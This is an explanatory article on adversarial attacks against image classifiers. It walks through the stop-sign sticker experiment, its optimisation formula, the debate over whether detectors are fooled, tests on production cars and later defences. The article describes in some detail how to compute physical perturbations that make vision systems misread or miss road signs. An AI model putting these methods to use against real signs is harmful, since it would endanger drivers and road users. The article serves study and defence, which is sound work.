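# How machine vision and human perception differ: the altered stop sign and related misclassifications

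## How an image classifier and a person each recognise a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier that labelled a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45". A person looking at the same sign sees a stop sign with stickers.

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each label in a fixed list. Engineers use classifiers to sort photographs, screen medical scans and recognise road signs for cars. On ordinary photographs, the better ones have matched people's accuracy since the mid-2010s. But a small or irrelevant alteration, like the one to the stop sign, can change a classifier's answer without changing a person's. Computer scientists study these errors because a car may act on them, and vision scientists study them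 for evidence about what a network computes from an image and whether a brain does anything similar.

### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, uses this size in its first example. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score for one label. It repeats this with different weights for every other label. A neural network puts many layers of such arithmetic between the pixels and the scores. The final scores depend on features computed by these layers, which are quantities such as the strength of an edge at some spot.

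Scores can be negative or large, so a function called softmax turns them into shares that sum to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With three labels:

confidence in label 1 = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The classifier's confidence in a label is the share that label receives. Here are made-up scores from a sign classifier with three labels for two photographs, one of a clean stop sign and one of the same sign with stickers.

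| Label | Score, clean sign | Confidence, clean sign | Score, with stickers | Confidence, with stickers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 3.0 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Speed limit 45 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Yield | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so its output changes from "stop" to "speed limit 45". The confidence in "yield" also rises, although its score stays the same, because confidence depends only on how a label's score compares with the others. Subtracting 5 from all three scores for the clean sign would leave the confidences unchanged. A photograph of a brick wall that matched every label badly, with scores of −2.0, −4.0 and −4.5, would still be classified as "stop" with confidence 0.82.

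The table has no row for "a stop sign with stickers" or for "none of these". The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked had the same limitation, with 17 labels that were all common American road signs. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tried rejecting any image whose top confidence fell below a threshold. This helped a little, but only a small fraction of images from unlisted classes received low confidence for every label. Their own method compares the whole pattern of scores with the usual pattern for the winning label. A photograph of a hammerhead normally raises the scores for other sharks too, so a high hammerhead score without them is suspicious. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) divides such methods into those that train a network with a reject option and those that process the scores or features of a network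 that is already trained. Both kinds let the classifier answer "unknown" at most, whereas a person would say that the sign is a stop sign with stickers on it.

A confidence of 0.67 also doesn't have to mean a 67% chance of being right. Researchers call a classifier well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence near 0.8 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but were no longer well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated. But calibration is an average over many images, so it doesn't guarantee that the confidence is reliable for one altered sign.

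### What training rewards

Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values, runs labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answers are. The usual loss for one photograph is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. This is 0.20 for the clean sign in the table and 1.41 for the sign with stickers, if a person has labelled the stickered sign "stop".

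The training program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that for softmax the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the confidence minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. For the clean sign, the slopes are −0.18 for "stop", 0.11 for "speed limit 45" and 0.07 for "yield". A training step therefore raises the "stop" score and lowers the other two, in those proportions. In the simplest classifier, the change to each weight is the difference between confidence and target multiplied by the input number that the weight applies to.

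During training on many photographs, any input that tends to be high when the label is "stop" and low otherwise gains a larger weight for "stop", whether or not it depicts part of an octagon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that because classifiers are trained only for accuracy, they use any signal that helps and do not favour an animal's tail or ears over other equally predictive signals. Some of these signals are patterns that people cannot see.

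In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify these pictures perfectly using any of at least three visible features: shape, the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), or location. Nothing in the pictures distinguished the intended feature from the others. People go by shape, but the network learned location, and when the experimenters moved the objects around, it did no better than guessing.

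Stop signs present the same ambiguity. The octagon, red surface, white letters and white border appear together on clean signs, so a classifier could rely on any mixture of them and do well. The sign classifier of Eykholt and colleagues was right on 91% of its test photographs, but that accuracy is very little evidence of which mixture it had learned.

### Three kinds of network

A network's design makes some rules easier to learn than others. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters across its whole input. A filter that responds to a diagonal edge responds to it anywhere in the image, so the network does not have to learn to recognise stop signs on the left and right separately. For the same reason, it could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. Most classifiers in this field, including the sign classifier, have been convolutional. Most learned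 from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used patches as small as 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The network had to learn from examples even which patches were neighbours. When trained on ImageNet alone, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million training images it equalled or beat them.

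A vision-language model learns from images together with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes one such model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a representation, a pattern of internal values. Training moves the representation of an image closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the same batch. To classify a photograph, the user writes some candidate descriptions and CLIP selects the closest. CLIP matched a standard convolutional network on ImageNet this way without using any of the ImageNet training photographs. It can choose only from the descriptions it is given, but the user can add others, such as "a stop sign with stickers". Other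 vision-language models write their own descriptions.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed so that a model errs while people still see the original object. The change, which is computed for this purpose, is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images with a hardly perceptible change that made a network misclassify them. Later authors also use it for visible changes. In a targeted misclassification, the model gives the specific wrong label the attacker wanted, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

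Computing a perturbation is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. In practice they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen wrong label. Perturbations computed this way are far more effective than random changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to people, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly.

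A perturbation computed to fool one network often fools others with different weights, an effect called transfer. Transfer was quite incomplete in an early test by Szegedy and colleagues, who computed perturbations on one digit-recognition network and tried the altered digits on a second with layers of a different size. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, and perturbations computed on the second caused 6.6% errors on the first. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reviews later experiments that found transfer between networks with different designs and training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no tests. Some perturbations also still worked after the altered images were printed and photographed.

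An altered image that fools one model can also fool others, so an attacker does not need the target model's weights. This transfer also matters for the comparison with people, because an error that many models share probably comes from something they have in common. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data come to rely on similar features, so a change that reverses a feature in one model reverses it in the others.

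### What a person brings to the sign

Much of the evidence on what people rely on to recognise objects comes from research on how children learn names. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed three-year-olds a small, blue, U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". They then showed the children seven other objects, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, and asked which were also daxes. Some had the same shape in a different size, some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. From about the age of two, children extend the name to the object with the same shape rather than the one with the same material or size.

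Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed thirty years of this work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. The first experiments were small by present standards, but the effect has held up. Young children whom researchers taught to attend to shape also went on to learn nouns faster outside the laboratory. They also note that shape is a strong default but not the only way people recognise objects. It guides the first guess about a new name more than the use of a familiar one, and people can recognise a dog from a silhouette, a cartoon or a paw sticking out from a blanket.

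People recognise a stop sign partly by knowing what it is for. *Beyond the Shape of Things* notes that adults name objects by both shape and function and tend to put function first. A driver knows that a stop sign tells traffic to halt, that speed limits do not appear on red octagons, and that people put stickers on signs. Eykholt and colleagues relied on that last fact when they made their stickers look like graffiti, which they expected most people to ignore. A person can treat the black and white rectangles as separate from the sign beneath them, but a classifier that gives only one label per image cannot label the sign and the stickers separately.

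In a standard classifier, signals run only from the pixels towards the scores. In the brain, signals from the eye pass through a chain of visual areas, and the late areas carry usable information about an object in under 150 milliseconds, according to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*. But *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that every forward connection in this pathway has at least one counterpart that runs backwards or sideways. A single forward sweep seems to be largely sufficient for objects in plain view, while partly hidden objects probably need more, as *Beyond core object recognition* explains. Stickers partly hide a sign, so feedback plausibly helps people recognise it.

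A driver can watch a sign grow larger for several seconds and look again at anything that was unclear at first. A car's camera also takes many frames, and Eykholt and colleagues assumed that the car would take a majority vote over them, but a standard classifier processes each frame independently.

### The brief-flash trial

It is hard to compare people and networks fairly, because a person who beats a network may have a better visual system or may just have had longer to look. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used a trial that removes most of this extra time, and variants of it appear throughout the literature.

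The observer sees an image for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for a second look. A noise mask, a patch of random texture, then replaces it for another 200 milliseconds and interferes with any feedback still under way. The observer then has to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, and so must choose from a closed list, as the network does. To get the network's answer, the experimenters add up its confidences for all the ImageNet classes in each category (over a hundred breeds for "dog") and take the category with the largest sum. Timings and lists vary. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) used 300 milliseconds each for the image and the mask, and three categories.

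The match between the observers and the classifier is not perfect. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* points out that feedback can reach the next lower visual area in as little as 10 milliseconds, so a mask that arrives after 200 milliseconds can shorten the feedback but not prevent it. The observers also have a lifetime of visual experience. And because the trial tests people when they are most hurried, they might not make the same errors at a road junction.

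Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 trials on images that they had degraded in twelve ways. Observers and three convolutional networks were about equally accurate on greyscale images, but the observers were more accurate on most of the others, by a wide margin when the images were noisy or blurred. Under heavy noise, one network classified almost every image as a bottle, while the observers still spread their answers across all 16 categories. The observers had no time for a second look, so longer viewing cannot explain that difference.

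## The stop sign that a classifier read as a speed limit

Before 2017, most adversarial examples existed only as image files. Researchers altered the pixels and fed the result straight into a network, though a few printed an altered image and photographed it from close up. Eykholt and colleagues wanted to alter a real object so that a network would keep misclassifying it while a camera moved towards it. This is hard with a road sign because the camera sees it from many distances and angles, and an attacker can add things to the sign but can't control the background. Changes too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to capture, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

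### Two classifiers and a search

The group trained two convolutional networks. The first, the classifier with 17 labels and 91% accuracy, learned from LISA, a set of photographs of American road signs. LISA covers 47 kinds of sign but has few photographs of some, so the group left out the 30 least common. This network was small, with three convolutional layers and one layer that turns the features into scores.

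The researchers trained the second network on a German benchmark. They had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones. The network correctly classified 95.7% of its test photographs and 99.4% of 181 photographs of stop signs that the researchers took themselves. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), a critique of the experiment, points out that both networks received only a crop of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

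To design the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues ran a search like the one that Szegedy and colleagues had used on image files. It looks for the perturbation δ with the lowest total cost:

cost = λ × size(M·δ) + unprintability(M·δ) + average over views of loss("speed limit 45")

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the image. Multiplying by M sets the perturbation to zero outside the permitted regions, which keeps the search off the background and gives the stickers their shape.

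The first term penalises large changes. Raising the number λ increases this penalty and makes the alteration subtler. The second term grows when the perturbation uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

The third term produces the error, because lowering the loss for "speed limit 45" raises the confidence in that label. Since the loss is averaged over many views, the search tends to select perturbations that work from all of them. Suppose one perturbation gives "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.90 from straight ahead but 0.05 from the side, while another gives it 0.55 from both positions. The first has losses of 0.11 and 3.00, an average of 1.55. The second has a loss of 0.60 from both positions, so the search selects it, even though the first produces a more confident error from straight ahead.

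Some of the views were photographs of the sign at various distances, angles and light levels, and others were computed variations in cropping and brightness. For each view, the program moved and rotated the perturbation to match the sign. Eykholt and colleagues used photographs because they suspected that computed variations alone would miss some of the ways an image changes outdoors.

They also noticed that the attack worked better with the mask in some places than in others. They hypothesized that altering some regions of a sign fools a classifier more easily than altering others, and that stickers should go on these weak regions. To find them, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours altering few pixels, and looked at where the alterations were concentrated. They then put the mask there and ran the search again.

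### Results from fifteen positions

Eykholt and colleagues made three versions of the altered stop sign. One was a printed poster that covered the entire sign and looked like a faded stop sign. The other two used stickers on a real sign. One set was shaped like graffiti of the words "LOVE" and "HATE", and the other was made up of black and white rectangles that the group called abstract art. They photographed each version from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and counted a success only if the classifier had labelled the clean sign correctly from the same position.

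The American-sign network labelled the poster "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, with an average confidence of 0.81. Each cell in the table below gives the winning label for the stickers and its confidence, with speed limits shortened to their number. The second network had no "45" label because German limits are in kilometres per hour, so its target was "Speed Limit 80".

| Position | Art, American-sign network | Graffiti, American-sign network | Art, German-sign network |
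| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ft, head-on | 45 (0.64) | stop (0.40) | 80 (0.88) |
| 5 ft, 15° | 45 (0.39) | stop (0.40) | 80 (0.94) |
| 5 ft, 30° | 45 (0.43) | 45 (0.25) | 80 (0.86) |
| 5 ft, 45° | 45 (0.37) | yield (0.21) | keep right (0.82) |
| 5 ft, 60° | 45 (0.53) | stop (0.39) | 80 (0.55) |
| 10 ft, head-on | 45 (0.77) | 45 (0.48) | 80 (0.98) |
| 10 ft, 15° | 45 (0.71) | 45 (0.58) | stop (0.75) |
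| 10 ft, 30° | 45 (0.47) | stop (0.34) | 80 (0.77) |
| 15 ft, head-on | 45 (0.79) | 45 (0.54) | 80 (0.98) |
| 15 ft, 15° | 45 (0.79) | 45 (0.67) | stop (0.90) |
| 20 ft, head-on | 45 (0.68) | 45 (0.62) | 80 (0.95) |
| 20 ft, 15° | 45 (0.67) | 45 (0.70) | 80 (0.97) |
| 25 ft, head-on | 45 (0.67) | 45 (0.58) | 80 (0.99) |
| 30 ft, head-on | 45 (0.76) | 45 (0.60) | 80 (0.99) |
| 40 ft, head-on | 45 (0.68) | 45 (0.54) | 80 (0.99) |

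With the art stickers, the first network produced the target label from every position, but some results were much closer than others. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" had a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" had 0.31. At 15 feet, head-on, the confidences were 0.79 and 0.05. Under softmax, the ratio of two confidences depends only on the difference between their underlying scores, which was about 0.2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. A slightly different crop or a passing cloud could plausibly have reversed the first result, but reversing the second would have taken a much larger change.

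The graffiti stickers succeeded from 10 of the 15 positions, or 66.67%. All five failures were at 10 feet or nearer, where the network classified the sign as a stop sign four times and as a yield sign once. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the lettering may not have matched the weak regions well.

The art stickers succeeded against the second network from 12 of the 15 positions (80%), and its confidences were more extreme, whether it read the sign correctly or not. From 15 feet at an angle of 15 degrees, this network labelled the sign "stop" with confidence 0.90. From 20 feet at the same angle, it labelled the sign "Speed Limit 80" with confidence 0.97, so high confidence did not mean that the stickers had failed.

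For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and classified it. The first network classified the clean sign correctly in every frame. With the art stickers added, it classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of frames, and the second network classified it as "Speed Limit 80" in 87.5%. A majority vote over those frames would have produced a speed limit for either network. Taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

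The method also worked on other objects. The first network classified a right-turn sign with a faded arrow as a stop sign from 11 of 15 positions, though usually with a confidence below 0.4. The method also worked on Inception-v3, a much larger network trained on ImageNet rather than only on road signs. A single sticker made it label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs. Another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4% of photographs, and it gave other wrong labels in the rest.

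### Missing controls

Eykholt and colleagues had full access to each network they attacked, including its weights. The search needs the weights to calculate how a change in the image alters the loss, and they left open whether the stickers would work on a network whose weights the attacker did not know. They also cropped each photograph by hand so that the altered sign filled the frame as the clean signs used in the search did.

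They later repeated the art-sticker test with crops chosen almost at random, requiring only that most of the sign was in the picture. On the first network, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70% on average, and 90% of the answers were wrong. The second network gave the target label 60% of the time, and all of its answers were wrong. Careful cropping therefore affected which wrong label the networks gave, but they rarely gave the right one even without it.

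The group compared the altered sign only with a clean one. They did not test stickers of the same size and colour in arbitrary positions, or stickers with an arbitrary pattern, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of optimising the stickers from the effect of covering part of the sign. If a network trained mostly on clean signs misread any sign with four rectangles on it, many of the errors would not be due to optimisation.

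The specific label is some evidence against this, because a network choosing at random among 16 wrong labels would almost never pick "Speed Limit 45" 15 times in a row. But networks' errors aren't random. The network discussed earlier, for example, classified almost every noisy picture as a bottle. "Speed Limit 45" might simply be this network's usual answer for an altered stop sign. It wasn't the usual answer for all altered signs, since the network mostly classified the altered right-turn sign as "stop", which was the target there. The search therefore very probably mattered, but its share of the effect is unknown. Testing a few dozen photographs of stop signs with arbitrary stickers would have given a rough estimate.

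There were no human observers either, so the researchers relied on their own judgement that a driver would recognise the sign, which hardly anyone would dispute. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes a similar attack, also assumes that people would probably notice the alterations to its signs and probably would not be fooled.

The lack of human observers matters more for the comparison between people and machines. A driver sees a full-sized sign on a post at a junction, while the network received 1,024 pixels cut out of that scene. A fair comparison would briefly show people the same small crops and have them choose from the same 17 labels. They might do nearly as well as they do on the road, or they might make quite a few errors. The experiment shows that the network's answer changed when a driver's would not have, but not how much of that difference would remain if both had the same information.

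### The dispute over detectors

Because no one crops a car's camera images to show only the sign, the car needs a detector, a program that searches a whole scene for objects, draws a box around each and labels it. Researchers already disagreed about whether altered signs could fool detectors when the sticker experiment first appeared.

Also in July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance would destroy any such perturbation. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of the prints with one type of perturbation. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect.

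But these perturbations came from a search on single images, without the averaging over views that Eykholt and colleagues used. One type, which Lu and colleagues had computed for a sign classifier, grew stronger with distance, reducing detection by less than a third at half a metre and by more than three quarters at 1.5 metres. They thought this was because its pattern was coarser and so easier for a camera to pick up from further away. Large rectangles are coarser still, which may partly explain why the art stickers worked as well from 40 feet as from 10.

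In October, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the clean ones. The group argued that an attack on a sign classifier is of no particular interest in itself, because no application has to label pictures already cropped to the sign.

They gave several reasons why the classifier might have been easy to fool. Cropping to the edges of the sign and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the attack's apparent robustness to both could be an artefact. The classifier's input is only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves little other detail for the pattern to override, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64. Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately, so a pattern has to work at different positions within the box. A detector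 can also use the sign's surroundings.

The random-crop test partly addresses the point about cropping, since the stickers still produced the target label in 60% to 70% of cases. The other points remained valid. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet produced a pattern that fooled a detector, but that such a pattern might exist.

Within two months, two papers described altered stop signs that fooled object detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four critics, presented their own signs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, but these signs needed large changes to work. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) replied with a new set of stickers in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake.

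Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave the full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Version 2 of the YOLO detector divides the scene into a grid of 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. It reports a stop sign if the stop-sign probability in any box is above a threshold, 25% by default. The new search therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability across all the boxes. It also moved and resized the sign within the scene, because a sign that moves falls into different cells.

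The stickers hid the sign from YOLO in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster that covered the whole sign worked about as well indoors and better outdoors, at 72.5%. The same poster, without being recomputed, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, so the attack transferred substantially between two detectors that work quite differently.

The critics were right that the original stickers did not fool detectors, but the reply showed that other stickers could. The new stickers made the detector miss the stop sign, rather than read it as a speed limit as the classifier had with the original stickers.

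### Production cars

None of these tests used the sign-recognition system of a car on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the systems in four recent car models from popular American-market brands. The researchers borrowed or rented the cars, put up signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past them at 5 miles per hour. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign on its screen when the driver would need it.

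They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the one from the 2018 detector paper, and computed each on two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. The five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successes were with the stop sign on the same car, and one used the Eykholt group's method, which had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in the original paper. This car was therefore easier to fool than the research models, while the other three cars were harder.

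Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were visible. Once these cars detect a sign, they store the result until they have passed the sign's location.

This makes hiding a sign much harder than the usual measurements suggest. If a car has m independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works with probability x at each, the attack hides a real sign only if it works every time, which has probability xᵐ. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, the attack needs to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 0.5 and there are five chances, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%, although a test that averages over frames would give 50% for both.

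When Wang and colleagues tested the Eykholt group's stickers on the detector they were designed for, the stickers hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. When the calculation included memory, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach fell to 6.6%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it displayed the stop sign correctly in all six of its combinations, and the one car that missed stop signs had it. The manufacturers don't publish their models, so Wang and colleagues could only speculate about other causes, such as how each company balances missed signs against false alarms. Three runs per combination also can't rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack with a 30% success rate would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

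All of these tests concerned hidden signs. Wang and colleagues left misread signs, the error in the original experiment, to future work. With a misread sign, the effect of memory would depend on what a car does when it detects a stop sign one second and a speed limit the next. If it keeps the first result, the stickers have to work from far away. If later results replace earlier ones, a speed-limit sign has to mislead the car at close range, and with a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate on the screen.

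False signs have worked better against production cars, as the calculation predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving cars past computer-generated patterns designed to register as road signs. The cars displayed a limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each set-up. The researchers moved the car away after every run to clear its memory.

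### Road-sign tests from 2026

Sign classifiers have changed a good deal since 2017, but printed patches still mislead them. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested four newer networks, two convolutional networks from the ResNet family and two vision transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16). They used the Eykholt group's method to compute the patches on separate sign classifiers, so any effect on these four had transferred from other networks.

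They also tried training the networks with written descriptions of the signs. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop", and training pulled each network's features for a photograph towards the description of the correct sign. The training included no altered signs. The table gives the percentage of German signs that each network labelled correctly.

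| Network | Clean signs | Signs with patches | Signs with patches, after training with descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 55.3 | 60.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |

The vision transformers did somewhat better than the convolutional networks, but even the best network mislabelled a third of the signs with patches. Training with descriptions raised the accuracy of all four networks by two to five percentage points. Compressing the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.7 points but lowered Swin-T's by 9.0. Like the 2017 classifiers, these networks classify cropped signs, so Lu and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

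Cars also make errors on unaltered signs. The British vehicle safety tester Thatcham Research examined the speed-limit displays of three cars. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* explains that regulators measure accuracy by distance driven, whereas Thatcham checks the display at every point where the limit changes. The best car scored 98% by distance and 90% by changes, and the worst scored 91% and 74%. All three sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the United Kingdom, such as 15 or 100 miles per hour, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The systems combine camera images with GPS data, as Awan (2026) notes in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, so some of these errors may not come from vision. A Belgian safety group found that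 Tesla's supervised self-driving system frequently exceeded speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

With ordinary errors this common, a sticker attack seems to add little to a car's problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made this case early on, calling the stickers "far from subtle" and pointing out that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a stop sign they should have, so a car has to cope with missing signs even when nobody is attacking it.

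This is a good argument about road safety, but it doesn't resolve the scientific question. A bag hides the sign from people too, whereas the stickers changed the network's answer while hiding very little from people.

### Why these marks

The search that produced the stickers tries changes, keeps those that lower the loss, and stops when it finds no further improvement. This doesn't explain why the stickers work. The hypothesis of weak regions adds little explanation, because the researchers identified those regions with the same search. A region counts as weak if changes there are effective, which doesn't explain why they are effective.

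The confidences suggest that the rectangles did more than cover up evidence for "stop". If that were all they did, the network should have become unsure and spread its confidence over many labels, as roughly happened with the graffiti at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the top label had only 0.21. But with the art stickers at 15 feet, "Speed Limit 45" had 0.79, and the other 15 wrong labels shared 0.16. Relative to those labels, the rectangles seem to have counted as evidence for a speed limit.

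One guess is that the rectangles' colours caused the error. American speed-limit signs have black characters on a white background, so at 32 by 32 pixels, black and white patches might activate the same features as blurred digits. Eykholt and colleagues did not try other colours or move the rectangles, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out. Colour would also do little to explain why a sticker led a classifier to label a coffee mug as a cash machine.

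Lu and colleagues also asked why the sticker error persisted as the camera moved closer, further away and to the side. Adversarial examples must be rare among ordinary pictures, or the network would do badly on its test photographs, yet here a whole connected range of pictures received the same wrong label. The network might have learned from many views of each sign to give the same answer from every angle, even when that answer was wrong. They thought it more likely that close cropping had removed most of the variation. The random-crop results weaken that explanation but do not exclude it.

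In either case, the network learned from training photographs of normal signs to give weight to those marks. Nobody had taught it that black and white rectangles on a red octagon mean 45 miles per hour, and it labelled every clean stop sign in the experiment correctly.

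## Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

People could easily see the stickers on the stop sign, but most research on why such errors happen uses changes that people cannot see. This lets researchers rule out the possibility that a change worked by covering part of the object. Szegedy and colleagues computed such changes for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They altered randomly chosen photographs until the network labelled each one "ostrich". Across 64 photographs, the average change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

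One possible cause was overfitting, in which a network learns chance features of its training images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations computed on a network trained on one half caused a network trained on the other to misclassify 5.9% of images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Because the two networks shared no training images, chance features of individual images can't explain most of these shared errors.

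Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets among all possible images, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every photograph. This did not explain why different networks would have the same pockets.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose an attacker may change each input of the simplest classifier, which only computes weighted sums, by at most a small amount ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε:

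change in score = ε × average size of the weights × number of inputs

No single input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a two-class classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its confidence in "speed limit" for a photograph of a stop sign is 5%, which corresponds to a score of −2.94 for "speed limit" relative to "stop". Changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction favours "speed limit" raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The new score is 2.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence in "speed limit".

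If the direction of each step were random, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.015, and the confidence would stay at 5%. Random noise therefore has to be much larger than a computed perturbation to do damage.

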